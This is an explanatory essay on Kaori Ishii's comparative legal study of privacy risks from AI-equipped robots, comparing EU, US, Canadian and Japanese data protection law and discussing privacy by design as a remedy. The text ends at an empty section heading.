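# Kaori Ishii's comparative legal study of privacy in robots equipped with AI

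## The article, its author and the privacy risks it identifies

*Comparative legal study on privacy and personal data protection for robots...* is an article by the Japanese legal scholar Kaori Ishii in the journal *AI & Society*. Ishii compares the EU, the USA, Canada and Japan to see whether the law protects people's privacy from robots that are equipped with artificial intelligence (AI) and can learn. She concludes that these legal systems deal with the problem only in part. She first recommends privacy by design, under which makers build privacy protection into a machine from the start, and then further technical measures. If AI ever surpasses human intelligence, she would keep a kill switch as the last resort.

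Such law covers personal data, meaning information about a person who has been or could be identified. The Japanese legal term is "personal information". Ishii takes a broad view of robots, and her bibliography ranges from household service machines to delivery drones and self-driving cars. The full title ends with the words "functional and technological aspects", which her abstract does not explain. The phrase probably refers to the uses people make of AI and the technologies behind those uses, since her abstract begins with these and links the benefits to the uses and the risks to the technologies. This account of her argument is based on the article's abstract, notes and bibliography.

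### Publication and author

The journal received the manuscript on 24 February 2017, accepted it on 22 August, put it online on 31 August and printed it in September 2019. The recommended citation gives the year 2019, which can mislead, because the article is best read as a picture of law and technology in mid-2017. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became law in 2016 but applied only from 25 May 2018, almost nine months after the article appeared online. Ishii cites the regulation in her notes alongside the 1995 directive it replaced, but no regulator had yet fined anyone under it. Most of the web sources in her bibliography carry an access date of 12 July 2017, so she evidently updated her references while the manuscript was under review. The technical news in her bibliography includes a Japanese program's first win over a professional Go player and Amazon's first drone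 delivery, both from late 2016. The article predates household robots that converse freely using a large language model.

Ishii became a lawyer at 25, according to *How Much (and How) Can We Protect Our Privacy?*, a University of Tsukuba staff profile from shortly after July 2014. She left her law firm for a company's legal department, where her work on Japan's new Act on the Protection of Personal Information led her into research. Chuo University, her current employer, dates her legal and company work to 1999–2004. She then taught at a graduate school for information security, and in 2007 she completed a doctorate at Chuo on the history of the right to privacy, with Europe and the United States as her main comparisons. She was an associate professor at Tsukuba from 2010 until she moved to Chuo in April 2019.

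Ishii was a visiting professor at Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University, from April 2016 to March 2017, and she submitted the article in February 2017. Ryerson then housed the Privacy and Big Data Institute of Ann Cavoukian, who developed privacy by design, and Ishii's bibliography includes the institute's materials. She also published two papers in Japanese on Canadian privacy law in May and June 2017, according to Chuo University's publication list. Her year in Toronto probably explains why the comparison includes Canada alongside much larger jurisdictions.

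Ishii had expressed her doubts about legislation before the article, saying in the Tsukuba profile that revising the law could not by itself reconcile companies' use of big data with the protection of personal information. The Japan Science and Technology Agency supported the research through its *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem* programme, for projects that assess information technology and propose ways for people and technology to develop together. The agency closed the programme on 31 March 2024.

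### What a robot adds to software

Robots collect data themselves, whereas a program on a laptop mostly works with data that people type in or other computers send. The American law professor Ryan Calo made this distinction in *Robot-Sized Gaps in Surveillance Law* (2015), arguing that robots differ from laptops because they "proactively explore the physical world".

A robot's exploration of its surroundings is hard to switch off because the robot relies on it to move around. Ishii quotes a background paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2016), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. According to that paper, an autonomous machine must perceive its environment and react to it, carry out planned tasks, work without human intervention and find its way around, sometimes among people. The images that keep a household robot from hitting the furniture also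 show who is sitting there. A user who tapes over a laptop's camera loses only video calls, but a robot with its camera covered may be unable to cross the room.

In *Robots and Privacy* (2012), a chapter that Ishii cites, Calo sorts the effects of robots on privacy into direct surveillance, increased access and social meaning. Direct surveillance is the most obvious, since a robot can carry sensors to places where no person could stand and watch. Increased access means that robots can enter spaces that used to be closed to outsiders, above all the home. Social meaning refers to the way people react to robots as if to social beings. Someone who would ignore a fixed camera may feel observed by a machine with a face, or may confide in it. In *How Social Robots Affect Privacy*, Lutz, Tamò-Larrieux and Fosch-Villaronga focus instead on autonomy, data processing and physical mobility. These are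 properties of the robot that can lead to the consequences Calo describes for people near it, so the two accounts fit together reasonably well.

In machine learning, a program derives its own rules from examples, and it needs a great many of them. The EDPS noted that an autonomous machine may also learn from its own experience. A recording of the kitchen can therefore both help steer the robot around the table and shape how it behaves next month.

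### The risks and the principles they strain

In her abstract, Ishii names four issues that have emerged from the use of AI: profiling, discriminatory decisions, lack of transparency and impeded consent. She adds the unpredictability of machine learning as a further difficulty. All five also arise in online services, so an account of privacy in robots needs to show how a robot produces each of them and what it makes worse.

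The risks can be compared with the eight privacy principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued in 1980, from which much of the world's data protection law derives. Ishii lists the principles by name in her notes. The matching of risks to principles here is based on the OECD text and should not be credited to her.

| OECD principle | What it asks of whoever holds the data |
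|---|---|
| Collection Limitation | Limit what you collect; obtain it lawfully, fairly and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent |
| Data Quality | Keep data relevant to the purpose, accurate, complete and up to date |
| Purpose Specification | State the purpose no later than the moment of collection |
| Use Limitation | Use or disclose data for other purposes only with consent or legal authority |
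| Security Safeguards | Protect data against loss and unauthorised access |
| Openness | Let people find out what data exist, why, and who controls them |
| Individual Participation | Let people see their own data, challenge them and have errors corrected |
| Accountability | Answer for compliance with the other seven |

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as health, habits or reliability. If a care robot follows its owner from room to room, its navigation log shows how fast she walks and how often she gets up at night. A change in either may point to illness, although nobody set out to collect medical data. The EDPS foresaw the same problem with self-driving cars, whose location records would give companies "an incredible profile of our daily whereabouts".

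An insurer's use of the log would strain the principles of Purpose Specification and Use Limitation, because the owner accepted the log so that the robot could find its way. Her daughter or her nurse may know that she has slowed down without harming her, but putting the same fact in an insurer's file breaks the norms under which she revealed it. This is a loss of what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Ishii cites, calls contextual integrity. Ishii's bibliography includes a similar case that involved no robot, in which the American data company Spokeo paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle charges that it had marketed information about people to employers and recruiters. Robots also make it harder to tell which data the law protects. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, points out that the boundary between personal and non-personal data is often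 unclear in practice. For example, a floor plan describes a building, but it becomes information about a family once somebody links it to the people who live there.

The EDPS paper explains how profiles can lead to discriminatory decisions. A learning system has no wider picture to check its training data against, so any bias in the data passes into its predictions. If people act on those predictions, the results become new data that appear to confirm the bias. A robot can complete this feedback loop through its own movements. Suppose a security robot in a shopping centre uses a model that rates one group of visitors as more likely to steal. It follows them more, so it records more of their petty offences, and its maker trains the next version on those recordings.

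Data Quality is the closest principle, but it fits badly because each of those recordings may be accurate even though the collection as a whole is lopsided. None of the eight principles forbids a discriminatory outcome as such. The OECD guidelines deal with unfair discrimination separately, in the part on how governments should implement them. A company could plausibly satisfy all eight principles and still run the robot just described.

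The EDPS gives two causes for the lack of transparency. Companies treat their methods as trade secrets, and even a willing company may be unable to explain a prediction, because the reasoning of a learned model may not translate into human terms. A legal order can overcome only the first. The second is known as the algorithmic black box, and in one of her notes Ishii quotes the EDPS's warning that the models which machine learning creates "will not be human understandable in most cases". The EDPS concluded that regulators should examine the training process and the data, because looking inside the algorithm would not help them. They might also have to build a second model to test whether the first is fair, and someone would then have to vouch for that model too.

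Robots are also opaque in a more basic way. A visitor to a house with a robot often cannot tell whether it is recording, or whether the images stay inside it or go to a company's servers, whereas a visitor to a website can at least look for a privacy notice. *Is it always watching? Is it always listening?* (2025), a study of people's worries about social robots in the home, refers to this uncertainty in its title. Opacity undermines Openness first, then Individual Participation. A person can ask to see a file and correct a line in it, but what a neural network has learned about her is spread across many numerical weights, so she has no equivalent line to correct.

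Consent depends on knowing what one agrees to, so it fails when transparency does, but robots also create other problems for consent. A robot records continuously, while a person consents only once, usually during set-up. It also records guests, children and repair workers who never saw the set-up screen. Its shape may also make people less cautious. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention to use the Robot?* (2022) cites findings that customers do not always understand what kind of data a robot collects, and that a humanlike body tends to lower their privacy concerns compared with a system that has no body. The second finding is preliminary, and people who worry less do not necessarily disclose more. Still, it is consistent with Calo's remarks on social meaning, and if it holds, people are least cautious around the machines with the most sensors in the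 most private rooms.

The principle at stake is Collection Limitation, because it calls for knowledge or consent "where appropriate". A Tsukuba thesis that Ishii supervised, on humanoid robots in the home, describes the likely result. In *AI and Privacy*, Onishi writes that consent becomes both harder to obtain and meaningless, because people keep clicking "agree" without showing what they want.

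Unpredictability differs from the other four because it affects the maker too. If a robot's behaviour depends on what it records after the sale, the company that built it cannot specify in advance everything the robot will infer or do, although Purpose Specification assumes that somebody can. Onishi lists the use of data beyond the foreseeable range as a separate risk for this reason. Humanoid robots would make purposes harder to specify even if they never learned anything new, because one machine may be assistant, carer, teacher and security monitor at once. Anguk Law Offices, a firm in Seoul, contrasts this with the self-driving car, whose reasons for collecting data can be clearly explained to a regulator.

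Robots that learn by themselves also complicate accountability. The EDPS asked who counts as the data controller, the party legally responsible for deciding why and how to process data, when a machine teaches itself, but left the question open. The problem is smaller for the many AI systems that do not learn continuously once they are in use. The maker trains a model, fixes it and sends out an update some months later, so the maker decides when the machine changes. A fixed model can still respond to an unfamiliar room in ways that nobody foresaw, but responsibility for releasing it is easier to assign. Responsibility is harder to assign for a robot that adapts on its own in each home, and Japanese policy favours such robots. *Design-Centered HRI Governance for Healthcare Robots* quotes a national research goal of robots that "autonomously learn, adapt to their environment, evolve in intelligence"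 by 2050.

All five risks concern information, but privacy in the home also has a physical side. *Is it always watching?* criticises privacy research in general for this focus on information. Its participants also feared for their physical privacy and safety, which rules on data collection hardly touch. A robot that enters a bathroom intrudes even if it stores nothing. The five risks also do not cover Security Safeguards, one of the eight principles, although a stranger who takes control of a household robot gains a camera that can move. Ishii was aware of both problems, as her notes on Japanese policy mention controls on "the invasion by robots into private spheres", on surveillance there and on unauthorised access to the machines.

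## How the article compares the EU, the USA, Canada and Japan

The EU, Canada and Japan each have a general statute on how companies handle personal data. The United States has no federal equivalent, so Ishii's discussion of US law draws on court rulings about police searches, reports by a consumer regulator and a draft law that Congress never passed.

The following example, which is not Ishii's, makes the four systems easier to compare. An elderly man owns a companion robot that sends video and sound to its maker's servers. When a friend comes to dinner, the robot records her trembling hand and soft speech. The maker's software infers that she probably has Parkinson's disease. The maker sells this inference to an insurer, which automatically rejects her application for life insurance. She never saw the robot's set-up screen and does not know about the inference. The law could regulate the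 recording, the inference, the sale or the rejection.

### The European Union

Ishii's main European source is the GDPR. She also cites the national regulators' 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the European Parliament's 2017 report on civil law rules for robots, and the German Constitutional Court's 1983 census judgment, which recognised people's right to decide how others use their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper, written for a conference of privacy commissioners in October 2016, was not legally binding.

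Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. Consent is the best known, but in the notes Ishii highlights two that don't require it: a task in the public interest, and the company's legitimate interests, unless the person's interests or rights outweigh them. Article 9 also bans processing sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, with exceptions that include explicit consent but not legitimate interests.

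Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right against decisions that software makes about them without human involvement, for example by profiling them, if such a decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result.

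The robot's owner probably has no obligations to his guest under the GDPR, because Article 2 exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes. In 2014, however, the EU's Court of Justice refused this exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. The exemption also does not cover the robot's maker, which remains responsible for the data on its servers. If the robot kept everything inside the house, the guest could hardly rely on the GDPR at all, even though local storage is good privacy by design, which Article 25 requires of data controllers.

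The maker might justify the recording as a legitimate interest, since the robot has to see people to avoid bumping into them, but it would struggle to justify inferring the guest's illness. The Court of Justice held in 2022, in a Lithuanian case about publishing the names of officials' partners, that Article 9 also covers data that reveal sensitive facts only by deduction. The maker would therefore need the guest's explicit consent or another exception to infer her illness and to sell the result. The insurer's rejection falls under Article 22 if no human plays a real part in it. A 2023 ruling extended that article to credit scores that a lender relies on heavily, so a company that only supplies the score may be liable too.

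Much of what a learning robot decides about people is too minor for Article 22 of the GDPR. It may keep closer to one guest or speak more slowly to another, and neither has a significant effect on its own. A guest also can't object to an inference she doesn't know about. *Responsible Personalisation* describes the GDPR's rules on consent, transparency, data minimisation and purpose limitation as directly applicable to social robots. That is legally correct, but makers will struggle to inform every dinner guest, and regulators will struggle to check whether they did.

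In 2024 the EU added the AI Act, which regulates AI systems by their level of risk, whether or not they process personal data. Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest rules would apply to the robot if its software counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. They may not apply if the maker sells the robot as a companion and it only incidentally infers illness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act and the GDPR. These would confirm legitimate interests as a legal ground for using personal data to develop AI, and would allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets. They would also postpone the rules for high-risk systems, the first of which were due to apply in August 2026, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Anyone applying the AI Act to a particular robot needs to check which timetable is in force.

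### The United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and Ishii cites three Supreme Court cases on it. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), federal agents had recorded a man's calls from a public telephone booth. Ishii quotes Justice Harlan's test from that case, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society be prepared to accept the expectation as reasonable. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police had searched a house by pointing a thermal imager at it. It reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Jones* (2012) about a GPS tracker on a car.

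These cases restrain the government, so they would help the guest only if the police wanted the recordings, and even then the protection is uncertain. The Court in *Kyllo* relied partly on thermal imagers not being in general public use, an argument that weakens for robot sensors as more homes have robots. The police could also get the data from the maker without entering the house. American courts had long held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. The Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ten months after Ishii's article appeared, but it has not settled how the Fourth Amendment applies to data from household robots.

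For companies, Ishii discusses the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. She cites its reports on online profiling (2000), consumer privacy (2012), connected devices (2015) and big data (2016), which recommend good practice but create no new duties. In the 2015 report, the most relevant to household robots, FTC staff advised companies to collect less data and build in security, but thought it too early for a law specifically on connected devices.

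The White House's draft Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, also from 2015, would have gone further. Its definition of a "covered entity", which Ishii quotes, covers almost any company that handles personal data in interstate commerce. Companies that used personal data in ways that were unreasonable in the context would have had to give people more information and control.

Without such a law, the maker can probably record the guest and infer her illness under federal law, as long as it does not mislead people about what it does. The federal health privacy rules do not help her because they mainly bind doctors, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors. Federal law is stricter about selling the inference to an insurer than about making it. A company that supplies information that insurers use to judge applicants may count as a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting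 Act, with duties of accuracy and disclosure. The FTC used that statute against Spokeo.

States have since filled part of the gap, and about twenty now have general privacy statutes. California's gives people the right to have their data deleted or to move it to another service, but *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) notes that it covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as revenue or the number of residents whose information they collect. A robotics start-up could fall below them. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 fits the example better because it expressly covers health data that a company infers by machine learning, and it generally requires consent. The guest's rights therefore depend on which state she is in. The federal act on children's online privacy is also poorly suited to social robots, according to *Is it always watching?*.

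### Canada

The Canadian Standards Association drew up a voluntary code of privacy principles that became a national standard in 1996. Parliament later wrote the principles into PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy statute for the private sector. Ishii notes that the EU's 1995 directive gave Canada a reason to legislate, because it barred transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection.

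Canada's PIPEDA relies more on consent than the GDPR does, and it has no general ground of legitimate interests. Consent is valid only if the company can reasonably expect the person to understand what she is agreeing to and its possible consequences. Even with consent, companies may use data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The owner is exempt, as in the EU, because he uses the robot for personal purposes. But the maker does not have the guest's consent for the recording, the inference or the sale. She has a good case against all three under PIPEDA, but the act has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22 that would let her contest the insurer's automated rejection.

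The Privacy Commissioner's discussion paper *Consent and Privacy* (2016), which Ishii cites, discussed whether people could still give meaningful consent in an age of big data and connected devices. It put forward several alternatives to consent, including bans on some uses of data and a new legal ground for processing data for legitimate business interests.

Enforcement is another weakness in Canada. In her abstract for *Privacy and Personal Information Protection Law in Canada* (2017), Ishii lists the limits of the country's ombudsman-style regulators among its main problems. The federal commissioner can investigate a robot's maker and recommend changes, but cannot fine it. Ishii also called for mandatory reporting of data breaches, which Canada has required since November 2018.

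Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure, and like the Fourth Amendment it restrains the state. Canadian and American courts have not always reached the same results under these similarly worded provisions. In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), which is not among the judgments Ishii lists, the Supreme Court of Canada found no breach when police used a thermal camera on an aircraft to measure the heat from a house. The US Supreme Court had decided the other way in *Kyllo* three years earlier.

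Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, would have brought in large fines and a right to an explanation of automated decisions with a significant impact. It lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The government then promised new privacy legislation, but PIPEDA remains in force until a replacement takes effect. Since September 2023, Quebec has required companies to tell people about fully automated decisions and to explain the main factors on request, which would give the guest at least part of what Article 22 offers.

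### Japan

Japan's policy papers deal with robots more directly than its privacy statute, the APPI, does. The 2015 amendment of the APPI, in force since May 2017, created a category of sensitive information that includes medical history. Companies normally need consent to obtain sensitive information, while for other personal information they mainly have to specify and disclose their purpose for using it. Committees of both houses of parliament also called for privacy by design while debating the amendment.

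The guest's illness does not fit clearly under either of these two sets of rules. The regulator's guidelines exclude information, such as a record of buying religious books, that only lets someone guess at a sensitive fact. Video of a trembling hand may well be excluded too, in which case the maker could collect it without consent. It is less clear whether predicting Parkinson's disease from the video counts as obtaining medical history. The sale would generally require her consent, because the APPI restricts transfers of personal data to third parties. She would have no specific right to challenge the insurer's automated decision. Onishi proposed new rules on profiling and, where people risk social exclusion, a right to object and to refuse automated decisions.

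For Japan, Ishii discusses the APPI together with *Impacts and Risks of AI Networking* (2016), a report by an expert panel of the communications ministry. The report covers networked AI in general, but its risk scenarios are about robots. The panel wanted both technology and institutions to keep such systems transparent and under human control. At a G7 meeting in April 2016, Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, circulated eight draft principles for AI research and development, and the other countries agreed to discuss the matter.

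Besides the controls on robots in private spaces, Ishii's notes on Japanese policy list two other kinds. One covers data and includes limits on collection, analysis and use, along with anonymisation, encryption and access control. The other covers biological information, including information about the brain. The controls on private spaces would protect the guest from physical intrusion, and those on biological information would cover her tremor if policymakers read the term broadly. However, all three were policy proposals and gave her no enforceable rights.

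Japan's AI act of 2025 did not change that. It promotes research and use and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but it contains no penalties. The reform of the APPI matters more to the guest. The cabinet approved a bill on 7 April 2026, and the Diet passed it on 10 July. According to *Preparing for the Amended Personal Information Protection Act*, a guide by the Japanese security specialist Yoshida (2026), most of the reform must take effect by July 2028, while some penalty provisions start on 17 January 2027.

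The amendment introduces administrative fines for four kinds of conduct, including certain improper uses of data and unlawful transfers to third parties. Selling the inference without consent could therefore cost the maker its profits from the sale. The regulator cannot impose a fine if the violation affects 1,000 people or fewer, so a violation affecting only the guest would not lead to one. It also cannot fine the maker for poor security, even if hackers steal the recordings. The new rules on facial data are more useful to her, because a company that extracts facial features will have to disclose certain facts about its practices, and people will find it easier to make it stop. PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) adds that the APPI also binds foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Japan, so the maker could not avoid the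 law by keeping its servers abroad.

The same amendment will let companies share personal data without consent if the recipient uses them only to produce statistics, which includes some AI development. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues, lawyers at the Miyake firm, explain in *The Amendment Bill and Generative AI* (2026) that the bill's definition covers general patterns in large amounts of data but excludes information about individuals. On that reading, the maker could perhaps pass the dinner recording to another firm to train a general model of tremors, if both firms published their plans and agreed on the terms in writing, but it could not use the exception to predict the guest's own illness. The exact boundary is still open because the regulator has yet to write the detailed rules.

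According to Watanabe's *The Diet's Deliberations on the Amendment Bill* (2026), this exception was the main point of dispute in the Diet because it covers medical histories with names and addresses attached. The Communist Party voted against the bill, and its newspaper, Akahata, objected in *Opening the Way to Violations of Personal Information* (2026) to the transfer of such records without consent. The conditions on use address part of this objection, but people still have no say before their records are transferred.

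### How far the finding holds

Ishii's finding that the law deals with these problems only in part still holds in late 2026, but it is hard to disprove because few laws solve a problem completely. In the example, the EU has rules for every stage from the recording to the insurer's decision, while the other three leave at least one stage to local law or have no specific rule for it. The largest change since 2017 is that the EU's highest court and Washington State's legislature now treat a company's inference that someone is ill as health data, which removes one of the easiest ways around the older rules.

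The lack of a special law on robots is weaker evidence for her finding. *Is it always watching?* criticises the absence of comprehensive privacy laws for social robots and calls for lawmakers to distinguish them from ordinary connected devices. Yet the GDPR already binds the maker in the example, and a robot-specific statute would not by itself ensure that the guest is told about the inference. Special rules would add more on physical intrusion, where data protection law offers little protection.

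Comparing the four systems can show that a gap in the law is avoidable, if one of them has closed it. It is less reliable for showing that a gap is universal, because the systems did not develop independently. EU pressure helped to produce Canada's statute, and Japan added safeguards for European data before the EU recognised its law as adequate in 2019. All four also draw on the OECD principles, which may explain why they all assume that someone can state a purpose when collecting data.

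Statutes and judgments also show little about what happens to an actual guest. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *Asking Professor Katsuya Uga about the 2026 Amendment* (2026), the Japanese legal scholar Katsuya Uga says that the regulator had issued only one emergency order in about twenty years because the legal threshold was so high. PwC notes that a company could also avoid criminal penalties for many violations by stopping once it received an order. The amendment lowers the threshold for orders, but Uga still regrets how narrow the new fines are. Readers cannot judge whether the guest is safer in Tokyo than in Toronto without knowing how often regulators inspect robots and what they do when they find a violation. Ishii also leaves out China and South Korea, both important markets for robots, so her results may not apply there.

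## The proposed remedies: privacy by design, technical measures and a kill switch

Ishii expects more from robot designers than from new statutes. Her first priority is privacy by design (PbD). She then wants engineers to develop measures that follow a person's choices from one context to another, and to examine ways of opening the algorithmic black box or achieving differential privacy. Her last priority is a kill switch. The dinner guest from the earlier example is a good test of these remedies because she neither bought the robot nor set it up.

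### The seven principles

Ann Cavoukian developed PbD in the 1990s and later, as Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, reduced it to seven principles. She argued in *Privacy by Design* (Cavoukian, 2009) that compliance with regulations alone cannot secure privacy, so organisations must make it their default way of working. The robot examples in the table are illustrations that do not come from Cavoukian or Ishii.

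| Principle | What it asks | In a companion robot |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive not reactive | Prevent invasions of privacy before they happen | Before sale, the maker tests what its recordings reveal about people's health |
| Privacy as the default setting | Protect people who do nothing | Out of the box, the robot sends no video or sound to its maker |
| Privacy embedded into design | Make privacy part of the core system | The robot steers by a coarse depth sensor that cannot make out faces |
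| Full functionality | Serve privacy and other legitimate aims together | The robot detects a fall on its own processor and sends an alert without pictures |
| End-to-end security | Protect data from collection to destruction | The robot encrypts its maps and erases them before resale |
| Visibility and transparency | Let outsiders verify the promises | A light on the camera's power circuit shows when it is on, and a laboratory can check the wiring |
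| Respect for user privacy | Put the individual's interests first | Anyone in the room can tell the robot to stop recording |

Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal scholar whom Ishii cites, adapted the principles to cloud-connected robots in 2013, largely by inserting robots into Cavoukian's wording.

Full functionality is the principle most open to doubt. Cavoukian calls the choice between privacy and other goals a false dichotomy, and Ishii expects PbD to advance both AI and privacy. The fall detector shows that this is sometimes possible. But if an ambulance crew must be able to look through the robot's camera in an emergency, the maker has to build in access that an intruder might also use. The maker can reduce that risk but not eliminate it. The principle works better as an instruction to look for a design that serves both aims before accepting a trade-off.

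Cavoukian also describes the last principle as "user-centric", but a guest's privacy can conflict with what the user wants. The user is the robot's owner, who may want it to remember his friends' faces.

### Why Ishii puts it first

Ishii calls privacy by design the most flexible, "soft-legal" and preferable approach to the problems of AI. The office of Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner also calls it "flexible and technology-neutral". The principles set goals and let engineers choose how to meet them, so the same list can cover both a vacuum cleaner and a care robot, and nobody has to amend it when a new sensor reaches the market.

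"Soft-legal" refers to soft law, meaning non-binding guidelines and principles that steer conduct. The world's privacy commissioners endorsed PbD in this form at their Jerusalem conference in October 2010. According to Cavoukian's primer *Privacy by Design*, their resolution encouraged organisations to adopt the principles and invited commissioners to promote them in policy and legislation. Japan's Diet took a similar step while amending the APPI. The Cabinet Committee of the House of Representatives passed a supplementary resolution on 20 May 2015, and its counterpart in the House of Councillors passed another on 27 August. Both resolutions stressed the importance of PbD wherever organisations handle personal data, but neither has legal force. Soft law is attractive for a study of four legal systems because countries with very different statutes can all adopt it without waiting for one another.

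Ishii probably prefers privacy by design mainly because, she says, it protects people "without specific efforts". She doesn't say in the abstract whose efforts she means, but makers certainly have to make some, so she presumably means those of the people whose data the robot handles. If so, she is restating the principle of privacy as the default, under which, in Cavoukian's words, "No action is required on the part of the individual".

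Default settings matter. The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr, who co-edited a book on robot law that Ishii cites, told a parliamentary committee that 88% to 92% of Facebook's users would never change their privacy settings. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he believed that Facebook knew this when it introduced such settings around 2010, and he called the result the biggest data grab in history. If he was right, a private default would have protected about nine in ten users with no effort on their part. Soft law can recommend private defaults, but a robot's maker still chooses the setting, and a maker that wants recordings for training has a reason to choose a less private one.

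### From soft law to a binding duty

In the EU, Article 25 of the GDPR obliges data controllers to build data protection principles into their processing, both when they plan it and while they carry it out. By default, they may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much they collect, what they do with it, how long they store it and who can see it. Ishii's label therefore fitted Japan better than the EU, where the duty was already law when she wrote, although it did not yet apply.

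The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained the duty in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Article 25 does not require any particular technology. A controller must choose measures that work for its own processing, be able to show that they work, and replace them when technical progress makes them inadequate. It may consider cost when choosing between effective measures, but it cannot use cost as a reason to have none. Much of the flexibility that Ishii valued remains in binding law.

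Article 25 binds controllers but only encourages producers, which leaves a gap that matters for robots. A maker that receives recordings on its own servers is a controller. But if the maker sells a robot to a care home and never sees the data, the care home is the controller and has to assess the software and switch off any function that lacks a legal basis. The care home may struggle to do that when only the maker knows how the robot works.

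Lawyers have also criticised the wording of Article 25. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, published six days before Ishii's article, found the provision stronger than earlier European law but unclear about methods and poorly addressed to the engineers who would have to apply it. According to Dewitte's *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design*, the American scholar Ari Waldman argued that its vague language makes it meaningless. That overstates the problem, since the Irish regulator fined Meta €265 million in November 2022 for breaching Article 25 after outsiders had harvested Facebook users' data in bulk. But a fine for a leak of that size gives a small robotics company little guidance on design choices such as which camera to buy.

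### Doubts about automatic protection

Pagallo raised a different objection in a 2011 chapter that Ishii cites, *Responsibility, Jurisdiction, and the Future of "Privacy by Design"*. He supported PbD but doubted that it could suit every situation. Self-enforcing safeguards can become paternalistic, because the designer decides in advance what people may do. They can also override national differences, because a machine applies its designer's reading of the law in every country where it operates. He wanted design to widen people's choices.

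Suppose a robot's software prevents it from filming anyone who has not consented. This rule protects a dinner guest, but it also prevents the owner from using the robot to film a burglar, or a carer who hits him. A judge could weigh the owner's interest against the other person's after hearing the facts, whereas the robot would have to do so immediately, from what its sensors pick up. This objection is weaker if the rule is a default the owner can change rather than a fixed prohibition, but then the guest's privacy depends on the owner's choice.

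Consent was also disputed. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, argued in Brussels in late 2013 that consent had become an empty formality because people click "agree" to avoid being left outside modern society. He proposed regulating how companies use data instead, Pfeifle reported in *Keynote*. Companies would have to assess the risks of each use, put safeguards in place and accept legal liability, and regulators would get more money and power. In return, companies could reuse data for new purposes without asking for consent again.

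Cavoukian and two colleagues objected in a blog post on 8 January 2014. By Cavoukian's (2014) account, Mayer-Schönberger replied six days later that they had misunderstood him. He wrote that he still valued privacy and that holding companies more accountable did not make consent unimportant, but that consent at the time of collection did not work in practice. Cavoukian's answer, *So Glad You Didn't Say That!*, which Ishii cites, welcomed the clarification but rejected the remedy. She argued that if companies need not state a purpose, nobody can hold them to one, which also weakens the other OECD principles. She added that regulating use addresses harm only after it happens and leaves redress to regulators who were already overstretched.

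Cavoukian, El Emam and Dix (2014), in *The Unintended Consequences of Privacy Paternalism*, conceded that nobody can be expected to read long privacy notices, especially when sensors collect data passively, so they wanted limits on purpose and use to apply by default. Mayer-Schönberger also wanted to spare people the notices, and the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide on a new use of data already collected. Mayer-Schönberger would let the company decide, under threat of liability, while Cavoukian would leave the decision to the person the data describes unless the company first removes identifying information.

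For the guest, each proposal makes up for a weakness in the other. A ban on insurers' use of inferred illnesses would protect her even though she never saw a consent screen, but only if somebody discovered the sale. A default that keeps recordings in the house would prevent the sale if the maker adopted it and the owner left it on. Cavoukian's exception for de-identified data is less convincing for robots than for hospital records, because a person's voice and way of walking may identify her even after the maker deletes her name, and the maker often wants to study those features.

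### Defaults for a machine that learns

Privacy defaults must be set before a robot starts work, but a robot that learns may later do things that nobody foresaw. Under the EDPB's guidelines, controllers must determine their purposes in advance, yet the guidelines also list "unpredictable processing" among the characteristics that controllers should take into account. The EDPB's general solution is regular review, because risks can change after processing begins.

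Review helps most when the maker has limited what the robot can do with data, whatever it learns. The maker cannot predict every inference the robot will draw from a dinner conversation, but it can build the robot to keep raw video on the machine and delete it after an hour. Those limits hold even if the learned model behaves strangely, as long as the model cannot change them. A ban on inferring illness is much harder to enforce, because the robot might start speaking more slowly to a guest who seems unwell without creating a record labelled "Parkinson's disease".

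*Responsible Personalisation* distinguishes customisation, adaptation and personalisation, which is useful for setting such limits. In customisation, the user sets the robot's options. In adaptation, the robot responds to its surroundings, for example by lowering its voice in a quiet room, and need not remember anyone. In personalisation, it adjusts to a particular individual. A private default could allow adaptation from the start and require a deliberate choice before the robot builds a lasting profile. The same paper warns that customisation takes effort and puts people with less time or technical confidence at a disadvantage. Under such a default, users who want a personalised robot would have to make the "specific efforts" that Ishii hoped to spare them.

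### Choices that follow the context

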